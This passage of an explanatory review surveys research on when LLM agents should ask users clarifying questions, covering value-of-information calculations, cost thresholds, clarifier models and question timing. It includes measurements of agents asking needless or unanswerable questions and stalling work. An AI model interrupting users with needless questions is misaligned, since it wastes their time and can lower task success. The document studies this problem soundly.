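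### The value of information

The two-cost rule treats every outcome as right or wrong. Real tasks have outcomes in between, and more than two actions. The more general quantity is the value of information: the expected utility of acting after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action available now. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user.) Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for a language-model agent:

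1. For each possible action, average its utility over the interpretations, weighted by their probabilities. The highest average is the value of acting now.
2. For each answer the user might give, update the probabilities and find the best action again. Average these results over the answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. This is the value of acting after the answer.
3. Subtract the value of acting now from the value of acting after the answer. Ask if the difference exceeds the cost of the question.

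In the running example, the agent assigns a 70 percent probability to "old" meaning "from before this year" and 30 percent to it meaning "replaced by a newer version". Archiving the right files is worth 10. The table compares an archive whose files nobody can retrieve with one whose files anybody can retrieve.

| | Wrong archive is irreversible | Wrong archive is easy to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the right action | 10 | 10 |
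| Utility of the wrong action | −20 | 5 |
| Acting now | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 |
| Acting after a perfect answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of information | 9 | 1.5 |

If a question costs 2, the agent should ask in the irreversible case and proceed in the other. Its confidence is 70 percent in both, so no rule based on confidence alone could get both right. The two-cost rule gets both right if w is the difference in value between the right and wrong outcomes, which is 30 in the irreversible case and 5 in the other. The thresholds are then 93 and 60 percent. The agent's confidence is below the first, so it asks, and above the second, so it proceeds.

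Dong and colleagues tested this contrast by having an agent play two games, guessing an animal and diagnosing a disease, where a correct answer was worth 1 and 10 respectively. If each question cost 0.05 and one question could reveal the answer, the two-cost rule would set the thresholds at 95 and 99.5 percent. They also tuned ordinary confidence thresholds by hand on the two games together. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a threshold of 0.9 worked best among the hand-tuned policies when a question cost 0.01, and 0.5 worked best when it cost 0.10. At 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing. A developer would therefore have had to retune the threshold when the cost of a question changed from one of these values to another.

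The best action now may be to do only part of the task. Suppose the agent could archive only the five files that both readings cover, and that this is worth 4 to the user under either reading. In the irreversible case, the value of acting now rises from 1 to 4, and the value of the answer falls from 9 to 6. An agent that overlooks safe partial actions will therefore overestimate the value of asking.

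### Questions that cannot change the action

A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Averaged over the possible answers, the agent's beliefs after asking equal its current beliefs, so the average value of a fixed action doesn't change. The gain comes only from switching to a better action after some of the answers. As long as the agent picks the best of the same set of actions, a free answer cannot make it worse off on average.

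This also applies to partial answers. Suppose the user can't remember what they meant but can say how they archived reports last year, and their reply is equally likely to raise the 70 percent to 80 or lower it to 60. If a wrong archive is easy to correct, the agent should archive by date either way, so the reply is worth nothing. If a wrong archive is irreversible, archiving by date has a utility of 4 at 80 percent but −2 at 60 percent. At 60 percent, the agent should therefore leave the files alone, for a utility of 0. The reply raises the agent's average utility from 1 to 2, so it is worth 1.

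Agents that ask in order to reduce uncertainty ignore how much the answer matters. A common measure is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty, usually measured in bits. Settling a 70/30 doubt gains 0.88 bits whether or not the archiving is reversible, although the answer is worth six times as much when it is irreversible. Asking which of ten equally likely names to give the archive folder gains 3.3 bits, although the answer hardly matters. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of information reduces to information gain when the agent's only goal is to be certain, asking carries no penalty, and it learns nothing by acting.

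### Acting as a way to learn

An agent can also find out what the user wants by attempting the task and waiting for a correction. To account for this, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add the expected benefit of a second attempt, minus the cost of the correction, to the value of acting. In their question-answering tests, an agent that reasoned this way needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it.

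When a wrong archive is easy to correct, archiving without asking can be better. Asking loses 2 every time, while a wrong archive loses 5 but happens only 30 percent of the time, for an average loss of 1.5.

This depends on the user noticing the error. Suppose an unnoticed error is as bad as an irreversible one (−20), and the user notices half of them. A wrong archive is then worth −7.5 on average, acting now is worth 4.75, and an answer is worth 5.25, well above the cost of the question. With these numbers, proceeding is the better choice only if the user catches at least about 93 percent of the errors. Stating an assumption helps because the user then catches more of them. Learning by correction works poorly for unstated constraints, because a job that breaks them often looks fine.

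### If nobody knows the costs

The researchers largely concede that nobody can say what an interruption costs or put a number on a lost file. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the assumption of known, fixed costs among the limitations of their work. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, although the fifth in a row is probably more annoying than the first, and they call the accurate modelling of mental effort an open problem. Derner describes the costs in *CATWAY* as a statement of preference, and did not ask robot operators for their preferences.

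The reply is that a developer cannot avoid choosing a ratio. Horvitz pointed out that thresholds that designers or users set directly imply an assumed model of the utilities underneath. The same reasoning applies in medicine. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. (The ratio is four and not five because, as in Derner's scheme, only the unnecessary biopsies count as a cost.)

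Under the two-cost rule, a threshold implies a ratio w/q of 1/(1 − threshold). A fixed threshold of 90 percent therefore treats every error as being as bad as ten questions, whether the error is a badly named folder or a permanent deletion. Letting the model decide when to ask also implies a ratio. The lowest implicit threshold that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured was 53 percent, which implies that an error is about twice as bad as a question. Another model's threshold of 91 percent implies a ratio of about 11. Two models had fitted thresholds above 100 percent, which no ratio can justify.

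This reply doesn't show which ratio is right, and the implied ratio depends on the assumptions behind it. If answers prevent only half of the errors, a threshold of 75 percent implies a ratio of 8, not 4. But rough cost estimates are often enough, because a mistaken ratio matters only for requests that fall between the right threshold and the wrong one. If answers prevent every error and an error costs as much as four questions, a developer who estimates eight will set the threshold at 87.5 percent instead of 75, and each needless question will waste on average at most half its cost.

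Underestimating a serious harm is worse. If an error costs as much as a hundred questions and the developer estimates ten, an agent that is 90 percent sure will proceed at an expected cost of ten questions to avoid asking one. When the harm is uncertain, the developer should use the average cost. If a deletion has a 90 percent chance of costing one question and a 10 percent chance of costing a hundred, the average is 10.9 questions and the threshold is 91 percent, even though the deletion will probably do little harm.

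Users can supply the numbers in a form they understand. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let them state how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and penalize the agent only for exceeding those limits. Users can also say how many questions they would answer to prevent one mistake of a given kind. If they would answer ten to prevent a lost report and two to prevent a misnamed folder, the thresholds are 90 and 50 percent.

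## Estimate the uncertainty and the value of an answer while the agent works

The two-cost rule requires the agent's confidence in its leading interpretation, and calculating the value of information requires a probability for every interpretation. A running agent has to produce these numbers itself, usually by prompting its language model. It also has to notice that information is missing.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about ability

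An agent asked to archive reports may be unsure which reports the user means, or it may know which ones but doubt that it can get the archiving tool to work. Asking the user helps only with the first problem. A single confidence score combines the two, so an agent with a low score may interrupt the user about something the user can't fix.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model report two numbers at every step. The first is request uncertainty, which is 0 if the request specifies every detail, 0.5 if it leaves open at least one choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 if critical details are missing. The model then picks an action and reports its confidence that the action will advance the task. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the instructions require the agent to ask the user, however confident it is about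 the action. Both numbers stay in the context for later steps, each with a short explanation.

The tests used 100 online shopping tasks and 100 simulated household chores. Half of the requests had details removed, such as the colour of a product or the object to be moved. The comparison agent reported one confidence score and had a general instruction to ask for clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The table shows the share of tasks on which each agent chose correctly between asking and not asking.

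| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 44% | 55% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% | 56% | 75% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 72% | 59% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 24% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17% | 21% | 51% | 72% |

The separate score helped in nine of the ten comparisons. But an agent that asked on every task would have been right about half the time, and only two models beat that rate on shopping. GPT-5.1 asked on 11 percent of the shopping requests with missing details. The shopping results may be poor because even a "complete" request can leave a size or style open, so some questions counted as needless may have been sensible.

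Matsnev prefers a different measure, F1, which combines the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asked with the share of its questions that it asked on such tasks. On the household tasks, using two scores instead of one raised average F1 by 73 percent. But an agent that always asked would get an F1 of about 0.67, and only two of the five models clearly beat that on these tasks.

Request uncertainty describes how much is missing from a request, not the probability that the leading interpretation is wrong, so a 75 percent threshold from the two-cost rule can't simply become a request uncertainty of 0.25. The best cutoff varied by model and task. When the cutoff rose from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 went from asking on 48 percent of underspecified household tasks to asking on 4 percent. The 0.75 cutoff gave DeepSeek its best household results but its worst shopping results. A higher cutoff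 also didn't always mean fewer questions. DeepSeek asked on about 57 of the 100 shopping tasks at a cutoff of 0.25 and on 64 at 0.5. Chance may explain some of this, because the cutoff was part of the prompt and each value needed a new run, but anyone who hopes to use the number as an eagerness setting should check that it changes behaviour in the intended direction.

Every model's action confidence scores were too high. Reporting extra numbers may also distract the model from its task. Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6 percent with one score to 27.0 percent with two, which could be due to chance. But DeepSeek's success on the household tasks fell from 54 to 23 percent, a drop much too large to be chance. In the failed runs that Matsnev inspected, agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do.

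### Doubt about a tool's parameters

A tool's definition lists the details it needs, called parameters, and often the values each one can take. This gives the agent a checklist. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use it to calculate doubt instead of having the model state a number. The model drafts possible tool calls and marks each detail it can't fill in as unknown. The agent then gives each parameter a certainty:

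- 1 if the request settles it
- 1/k if it could take any of k values
- a tiny number (0.0001 in the tests) if there is no limit to the possible values

The certainty of a call is the product of the certainties of its arguments. Suppose the archiving tool needs a rule for choosing files, with two options, and a destination, with three. If the request settles neither, the certainty of any complete call is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The value of a question is how much the answer is expected to raise the certainty of the best call. Asking about the rule would raise it to 1/3, a gain of 1/6. Asking about the destination would raise it to 1/2, a gain of 1/3, so the agent asks about the destination first.

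That might be the wrong order, because the formula is based on the number of options and doesn't include the consequences. If the destinations are three folders that everyone can browse, the agent asks about folders before it asks which reports to move. The formula also treats every option as equally likely, even if nearly all users choose the same one.

To avoid repetition, the agent subtracts a penalty (0.5 in the main tests) from a question's value for each earlier question about the same parameter. It stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a tenth of the certainty of the best call, when that certainty passes a set level, or when it reaches a limit on questions. The first question about a parameter carries no penalty, and under these formulas its gain is (k − 1) times the current certainty, which is always more than a tenth of that certainty. An eagerness setting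 that changed only the penalty would therefore reduce repeated questions but not first ones. To shift the asking threshold, a developer would need to penalize every question.

Suri and colleagues tested the method on 716 requests covering documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and file systems. With GPT-4o, an older model, it got 59.7 percent of tool calls fully right on ambiguous requests and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best competing agent, which had the tool definitions in its prompt, got 55.7 percent right with 2.56 questions. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 removed 18 to 27 percent of the questions and changed the accuracy measures by less than 3 percent, so most of the removed questions did little to improve accuracy.

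The agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when requests already contained all the necessary information. Failure to ask a needed question is harder to see in these results. If the model fills in a plausible guess instead of marking a detail as unknown, the formula treats the parameter as settled, so no uncertainty remains to prompt a question.

### Doubt that appears after a tool call

Some gaps in a user's request appear only after the agent starts work. A tool call may fail because the user never supplied an order number, or a search may return two files where the user expected one. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a small second model that takes the result of each tool call and outputs either a question for the user or a statement that none is needed.

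They trained this model (the clarifier) on customer-service tasks, using a simulated user and a score for each question. The score is the change in the average log-probability that the clarifier assigns to each word or word fragment of the user's true goal:

score = average log P(goal, given the conversation, question and answer) − average log P(goal, given the conversation alone)

During training, the average score rose to about 0.15, meaning that a question and its answer made each fragment of the true goal about 16 percent more probable. Asking nothing scores 0, and a question that only adds clutter can score below 0, so the clarifier learns not to ask it. Calculating the score requires the true goal, which is available only in training, so in use the clarifier relies on what it has learned.

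Across five agents, the clarifier raised average success from 23.6 to 27.3 percent while asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0 percent. Most of the gain came from just 50 airline tasks, and success on the 115 retail tasks rose by only 1.4 points.

The agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded on 15.4 percent of tasks with vague requests, 17.8 percent with the clarifier, and 18.0 percent with the whole goal from the start. The clarifier therefore provided nearly all the benefit of having the missing information. Because the agent still failed over 80 percent of tasks when nothing was missing, the remaining failures came mostly from lack of ability, and making it ask more questions would have helped little.

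Asking more questions could also do harm. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, the success rate rose from about 15 percent to over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that redundant exchanges clutter the agent's context. If so, a needless question reduces accuracy and takes up the user's time. The training score doesn't account for that time. Like other measures of information gain, it also leaves out the harm from an error.

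### Calculate the value before asking

The algorithm of Dong and colleagues does account for what is at stake. It estimates the value of information, meaning how much better the agent can expect to do after an answer, for each question it might ask:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible intent.
2. It writes a few candidate questions (five in the guessing games).
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each intent. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the intents gives the chance of each answer.
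4. For each possible answer, the model estimates the probabilities again as if the user had given that answer.
5. The agent uses these numbers to calculate the value of information and subtracts the cost of the question, which gives the question's net value.
6. If the highest net value is above zero, the agent asks that question and repeats the process with the real answer. Otherwise it acts. A limit on questions also ends the loop.

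In the irreversible archive example, the right action is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −20, and asking a question subtracts 2. Acting at 70 percent confidence is worth 1. Suppose the agent considers asking whether "old" means "from before this year", and the model estimates that either answer would leave it 95 percent sure of one reading. Acting would then be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so the net value of the question is 8.5 − 1 − 2 = 5.5 and the agent asks. After the answer, removing all remaining doubt could add only 1.5, less than the 2 that another question would subtract, so the agent archives the files.

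Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients
- choosing among three flights for a user whose last five choices are known
- buying a product from a description with details removed

The competing agents asked no questions, asked a fixed number, asked whenever the model judged it necessary, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

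In one diagnosis, the agent with a 90 percent confidence threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly chose irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent continued to the thirteenth question and correctly diagnosed constipation. In an animal game, the value-of-information agent settled on the alpaca after eight questions at only 55 percent confidence, while the threshold agent asked nine more questions to reach the same answer. A rule that weighs the value of an answer against the burden of asking should produce this behaviour, since a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal.

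The paper reports that the algorithm matched or beat the best hand-tuned competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows the algorithm's scores with Gemini as the penalty for asking questions increased. Each score is the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the penalties for the questions asked.

| Cost of a question | Best tuned competitor | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|
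| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

This comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers chose the competitors' best settings after seeing the results. Still, when a question cost 0.20, the agent would have done better by never asking. The stopping rule should prevent this, so the agent must have overestimated what the answers were worth. In the full results, the agent also lost by small margins three times at the lower costs. One loss, with GPT-4.1 and a question cost of 0.01, was to an agent that asked as many questions as the limit allowed and scored 14.40 against 14.14.

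The cost is a natural thing for an eagerness setting to control, since a user who wants fewer questions can raise it. How much a higher cost reduces the number of questions depends on the model. The table gives the average number of questions.

| Task | GPT-4.1, cost 0.01 | GPT-4.1, cost 0.05 | Gemini, cost 0.01 | Gemini, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 11.8 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Diagnosis | 8.1 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
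| Flights | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Shopping | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Raising the penalty for each question fivefold halved the number of questions Gemini asked about animals but barely changed the number GPT-4.1 asked. Both models asked only slightly fewer questions about diagnoses, which makes sense because much more was at stake.

To keep the calculation manageable, the algorithm allows only questions with a short list of possible answers, such as yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and the agent picks its final action from a fixed set. This leaves out much of what makes a clarifying question useful. If the agent asks "Which reports should I archive?", the user might reply "only the ones from the Leeds office", an interpretation the agent had not considered. A yes-or-no question about dates wouldn't reveal that, and the agent can't calculate the value of learning something it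 hasn't thought of. The problem doesn't arise in the guessing games because the right answer is always on the list.

The algorithm also looks only one question ahead. Suppose the agent is unsure which reports to archive and which store to use, with two equally likely options for each. Getting both right is worth 10, getting either wrong is worth −20, and leaving the files alone is worth 0. With no answers, the agent should leave the files alone. With one answer, it should still do so, because it would have only a 50 percent chance of being right. With both answers, acting would be worth 10, which is more than the 4 deducted for asking two questions. But the agent never asks the first question, because one answer by itself appears worthless.

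### REVOIR: interpretations in words, and corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues remove some of these restrictions with their method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). It also looks only one question ahead, but it doesn't need a ready-made list of intents. In the question-answering version, the model writes up to five interpretations in ordinary language and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the probabilities, so scores of 7 and 3 become 70 and 30 percent. The model then writes five questions and predicts, in free text, how the user would reply to each one under every interpretation.

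Messages within the user's word budgets get no penalty. A message twice as long as its budget gets a penalty of 1, which equals the value of the best possible answer. If the agent's budget is 100 words, a 150-word question gets a penalty of 0.5.

The agent compares asking a question with acting on its leading interpretation and possibly being corrected. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability that this interpretation is right, so 70 percent confidence gives a 30 percent chance. This estimate assumes that the user will notice every wrong interpretation.

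The question-answering tests used ambiguous questions, whose valid answer depended on what the user meant. A judge model scored each final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows three of the budgets tried with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

| Word budget (agent, user) | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions + corrections, if allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
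| 200, 100 | 3.95 | 0.544 | 1.73 + 1.34 | 0.562 |
| 400, 200 | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |

The budget worked much like an eagerness setting, with larger budgets leading to more questions. Going from the smallest budget to the largest added 3.6 questions but raised the score by only 0.016. For comparison, the model scored 0.495 when it answered at once and 0.619 when it only had to rephrase the reference answer. When users could correct answers, the agent asked about half as many questions at every budget. Total interruptions fell at the larger budgets but rose slightly at the smallest, from 1.94 to 2.24.

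REVOIR improved on a simple agent mostly by asking fewer questions. When corrections weren't allowed, it scored 0.537 with 1.94 questions, while ReAct, a standard design in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each step, scored 0.541 with 3.8. With GPT-5.4-mini, a variant of REVOIR that counted certainty as valuable in itself and an agent with a fixed uncertainty threshold both scored close to REVOIR, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

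With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering immediately than any of the agents that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The judge did not deduct points for length, so answers that covered several interpretations were rated better than they might be by a user who wanted one name.

The simulated users are another weak point. In a check with nine volunteers, people agreed with the simulator's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. But they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users would probably have corrected the agent less often. When the simulated user gave useless replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time, the method still scored highest without corrections, and came first or very close to it with them.

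### Household planning

In the second set of tests, agents prepared breakfasts in a text simulation for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences that the agent satisfied. All the agents used Llama 3.1 70B. "Known" users are those whose preferences appeared in the training data of the fine-tuned policy, a model trained to ask about these preferences.

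| Agent | Known users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28% | 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36% | 37% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44% | 43% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52% | 51% | 22 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 35% | 33% | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 52% | 50% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 59% | 56% | 2.0–2.1 |
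| Has all the preferences | 66% | 66% | 0 |

With no training, the agent scored 56 to 59 percent, against about 44 percent for the fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Those scores depend on including example profiles of known users in the prompt. When the agent served a known user, the examples included that user's own profile, so 56 percent is the better guide to how it would do with a stranger. Without examples, it scored about 50 percent, still ahead of the fine-tuned policy.

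The way the agent represented its uncertainty mattered even more, because a correct rule for deciding when to ask doesn't help much if the probabilities it uses are poor. One version of the agent compared complete profiles of what the user might like, and another kept a separate probability for each preference. Both versions used the same rule, but without examples, the one with complete profiles did no better than ReAct.

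Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Those agents could ask questions while they cooked, but REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started, which if anything put it at a disadvantage. The penalty for each question was set at only 0.0005 because the competing agents ignored such penalties, so these tests provide little evidence of how REVOIR behaves when the penalty for interrupting is high.

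### More reasoning led to fewer questions

Giving a model more time to think does not seem to replace estimating uncertainty and the value of an answer. Many current models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text they produce to work through a problem before they respond. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as a ReAct agent at five effort levels. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

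Their explanation is that the models spend the extra reasoning on improving their answer under the interpretation they already have, rather than on checking that interpretation. This fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The models tested are also the smaller ones in their families, and when corrections were possible, the prompt encouraged them to commit to an answer early. Still, if a product lets users adjust reasoning effort and eagerness separately, turning up the effort may make the agent ask less even when the eagerness setting stays the same. Developers should therefore measure how often the agent asks at each available effort level.

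### Computing cost and the source of the probabilities

| Method | Extra computing | Source of the numbers when in use |
|---|---|---|
| Matsnev | Some extra text in each model call | The model's own rating of the request |
| Suri and colleagues | About 22,000 input tokens, against 14,000–18,000 for simpler agents | A count of options, after the model marks what is unknown |
| Deng and colleagues | A small model runs after each tool call | Learned in training |
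| Dong and colleagues | About 17 model calls to weigh five yes-or-no questions | Probabilities that the model states |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | 10,600–21,500 tokens, against 2,600 for ReAct | The model's scores for how well each interpretation fits |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The figure of 17 calls follows from the steps of the algorithm: one to estimate the probabilities, one to write the questions, five to predict answers and ten to re-estimate the probabilities.)

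REVOIR used four to eight times as many tokens as ReAct on the small Llama model. At the lowest budget, it asked about two fewer questions per conversation, with roughly the same quality of answer. The extra computation is probably worthwhile if each question takes a person a minute, but not if the extra calls make every user wait, including those whose requests were clear. An agent that used computing power less selectively, drafting 20 possible next steps and taking a majority vote on whether to ask, used more tokens than REVOIR (73,900) and asked 5.6 questions, but it also scored higher, at 0.564.

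All of these methods depend on the model's judgement. Language models also compute a probability for each word they produce, but many commercial services don't expose these figures, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid them because typos and text length can change them without changing the meaning. The scores they use instead can overstate the uncertainty. If a model gives the right interpretation 10 and an unlikely one 5, the scores convert to 67 and 33 percent, even if the real odds are 19 to 1, and the agent would ask too many questions. Dong and colleagues found the stated probabilities reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where errors were supposed to matter most.

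An agent can combine the methods that need little computing with those that need more. Deng and colleagues recommend using clarification only when it is still unclear what the user wants. An agent could check the request and the tool's parameters at each step, and simulate answers only when that check finds a gap. If the check misses nine out of ten incomplete requests, as GPT-5.1 did on the shopping tasks, the agent will never calculate the value of asking about the missed ones. It makes sense to let the check raise many false alarms, since a false alarm uses some computing but does not interrupt the user.

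## Choose which question to ask and at what point in the task

An agent that has decided to ask a question still has to choose what to ask and when. The rules above mostly assign every question the same burden, but a user can answer "Which version do you have?" in seconds and may spend ten minutes on "What is the state of the cache?" without finding the answer. A question is also more useful before the agent has built on a wrong guess than afterwards.

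### Details that matter and that the user knows

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied the content of questions in *Asking What Matters*, using software problem reports like those in *Ambig-SWE*. They read experts' notes on 112 vague reports and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 reports three times each, leaving out different categories. An agent based on Seed OSS 36B, a mid-sized open model, solved 23.7 percent of 700 of these rewrites without asking questions, compared with 43.8 percent when the reports were complete.

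To find which categories mattered most, the team trained simple models to predict success from the categories present in each report. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among its inputs. The table compares each category's share of the credit with the share of questions two models asked about it. CLARITI is a small model the team trained to write questions.

| Missing information | Example | Share of credit | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
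|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce | A command that triggers the bug | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | A missing API document | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

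The margins of error overlap, so the order is only a rough guide. The team also argues that people tend to leave out less important details, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how many of the vague reports lack error information, 65 percent in one place and 33 percent in another.

Even an important question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the shortened report lacked the answer and the complete report contained it. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or run. For example, "Which Python version?" is answerable, but "What is the optimal version?" usually isn't. A new assistant could probably tell the agent whether the team still opens the March report, but not what the company's retention policy is. The complete report is an imperfect stand-in for a person, who may know more than they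 wrote down or may have forgotten some of it.

These two findings became part of the reward for training CLARITI. A judge model scored each set of questions from 0 to 1 on four measures:

1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity:** the share that don't resemble each other or the questions asked about other reports.
3. **Answerability:** the share that the complete report answers.
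4. **Relevance:** the average weight of the questions' categories, with the most credit for error information.

The reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity earns nothing on the later measures. Without the redundancy check, the model could score well on answerability by asking about things the user had already said. The team didn't reward the agent's success directly, because that would have required running the agent in full for every set.

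They then tested the questions on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 as the simulated user. All the questions came before the agent started work.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
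| CLARITI, trained without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| None needed (complete report) | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI completed three more of the 250 tasks than GPT-5, so the two performed about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41 percent fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information, but the simulated user could answer fewer than four in ten of its questions. In one case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked nothing.

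### Why extra questions can hurt even when they are free

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as question sets grew, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. The proof that a free answer can't make an agent worse off on average assumes that the agent reasons perfectly, but clutter in the context or a user's wrong guess can mislead a real model. If the number of questions is limited, a poor question also takes the place of a better one.

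The version trained without the answerability score gives weaker support than it seems to for the team's claim that unanswerable questions reduce performance. It still solved slightly more tasks than an agent that asked nothing, so its questions seem more useless than harmful. Its share of answerable questions was also about the same as GPT-5 nano's, yet GPT-5 nano's questions helped more, so something besides answerability must have made the difference.

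### How quickly an answer loses its value

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested timing separately from the agent's skill at asking. For 84 of the incomplete requests from *LHAW*, they first counted how many actions each agent needed when the request was complete. Then they ran the incomplete version with the question tool switched off. After 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of that number of actions, they inserted a user message with the missing detail, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

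The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one model working on one task.

| Missing detail | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
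| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10 percent of the way through a task raised the success rate by 38 percentage points. The gain fell to 10 points at 30 percent and was gone by 70 percent. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 percent point comes after one or two. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but the models defaulted to JSON, a format meant for programs. A correction at 10 percent fixed this at once. By 50 percent, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90 percent all three had finished in the wrong format.

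Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should check the goal within the first tenth of a task but can ask about inputs until about halfway. The evidence for the later deadline is weak. On MCP-Atlas, the gain from learning the input fell from 13 points at 10 percent of the way through the task to 3 points, or about one case out of 28, at 30 and 50 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, the value of learning the goal held up over the task about as well as the value of learning the input. The constraint results come from SWE-Bench Pro alone, because the agents performed very poorly on the constraint tasks in the other two benchmarks even with complete requests.

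The paper's table gives little support to another claim in its abstract, that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Results drop clearly below the "never told" column only for inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90 percent, a difference of about two cases. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer at 90 percent still added 12 to 25 points. A statistical test showed a clear benefit up to the 30 percent point for goals and constraints, and only in tasks that always fail without the missing detail. With so few cases, the lack of a clear benefit later doesn't show that late answers are useless.

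The team explains the decline with a simple bound. If C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing detail, then:

value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

If six of the first ten actions depended on the goal, the answer is worth at most 40 percent of its initial value. This bound assumes the agent can't undo those actions. Code is usually easy to change, which may be why late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of its tasks also took only one action when complete, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

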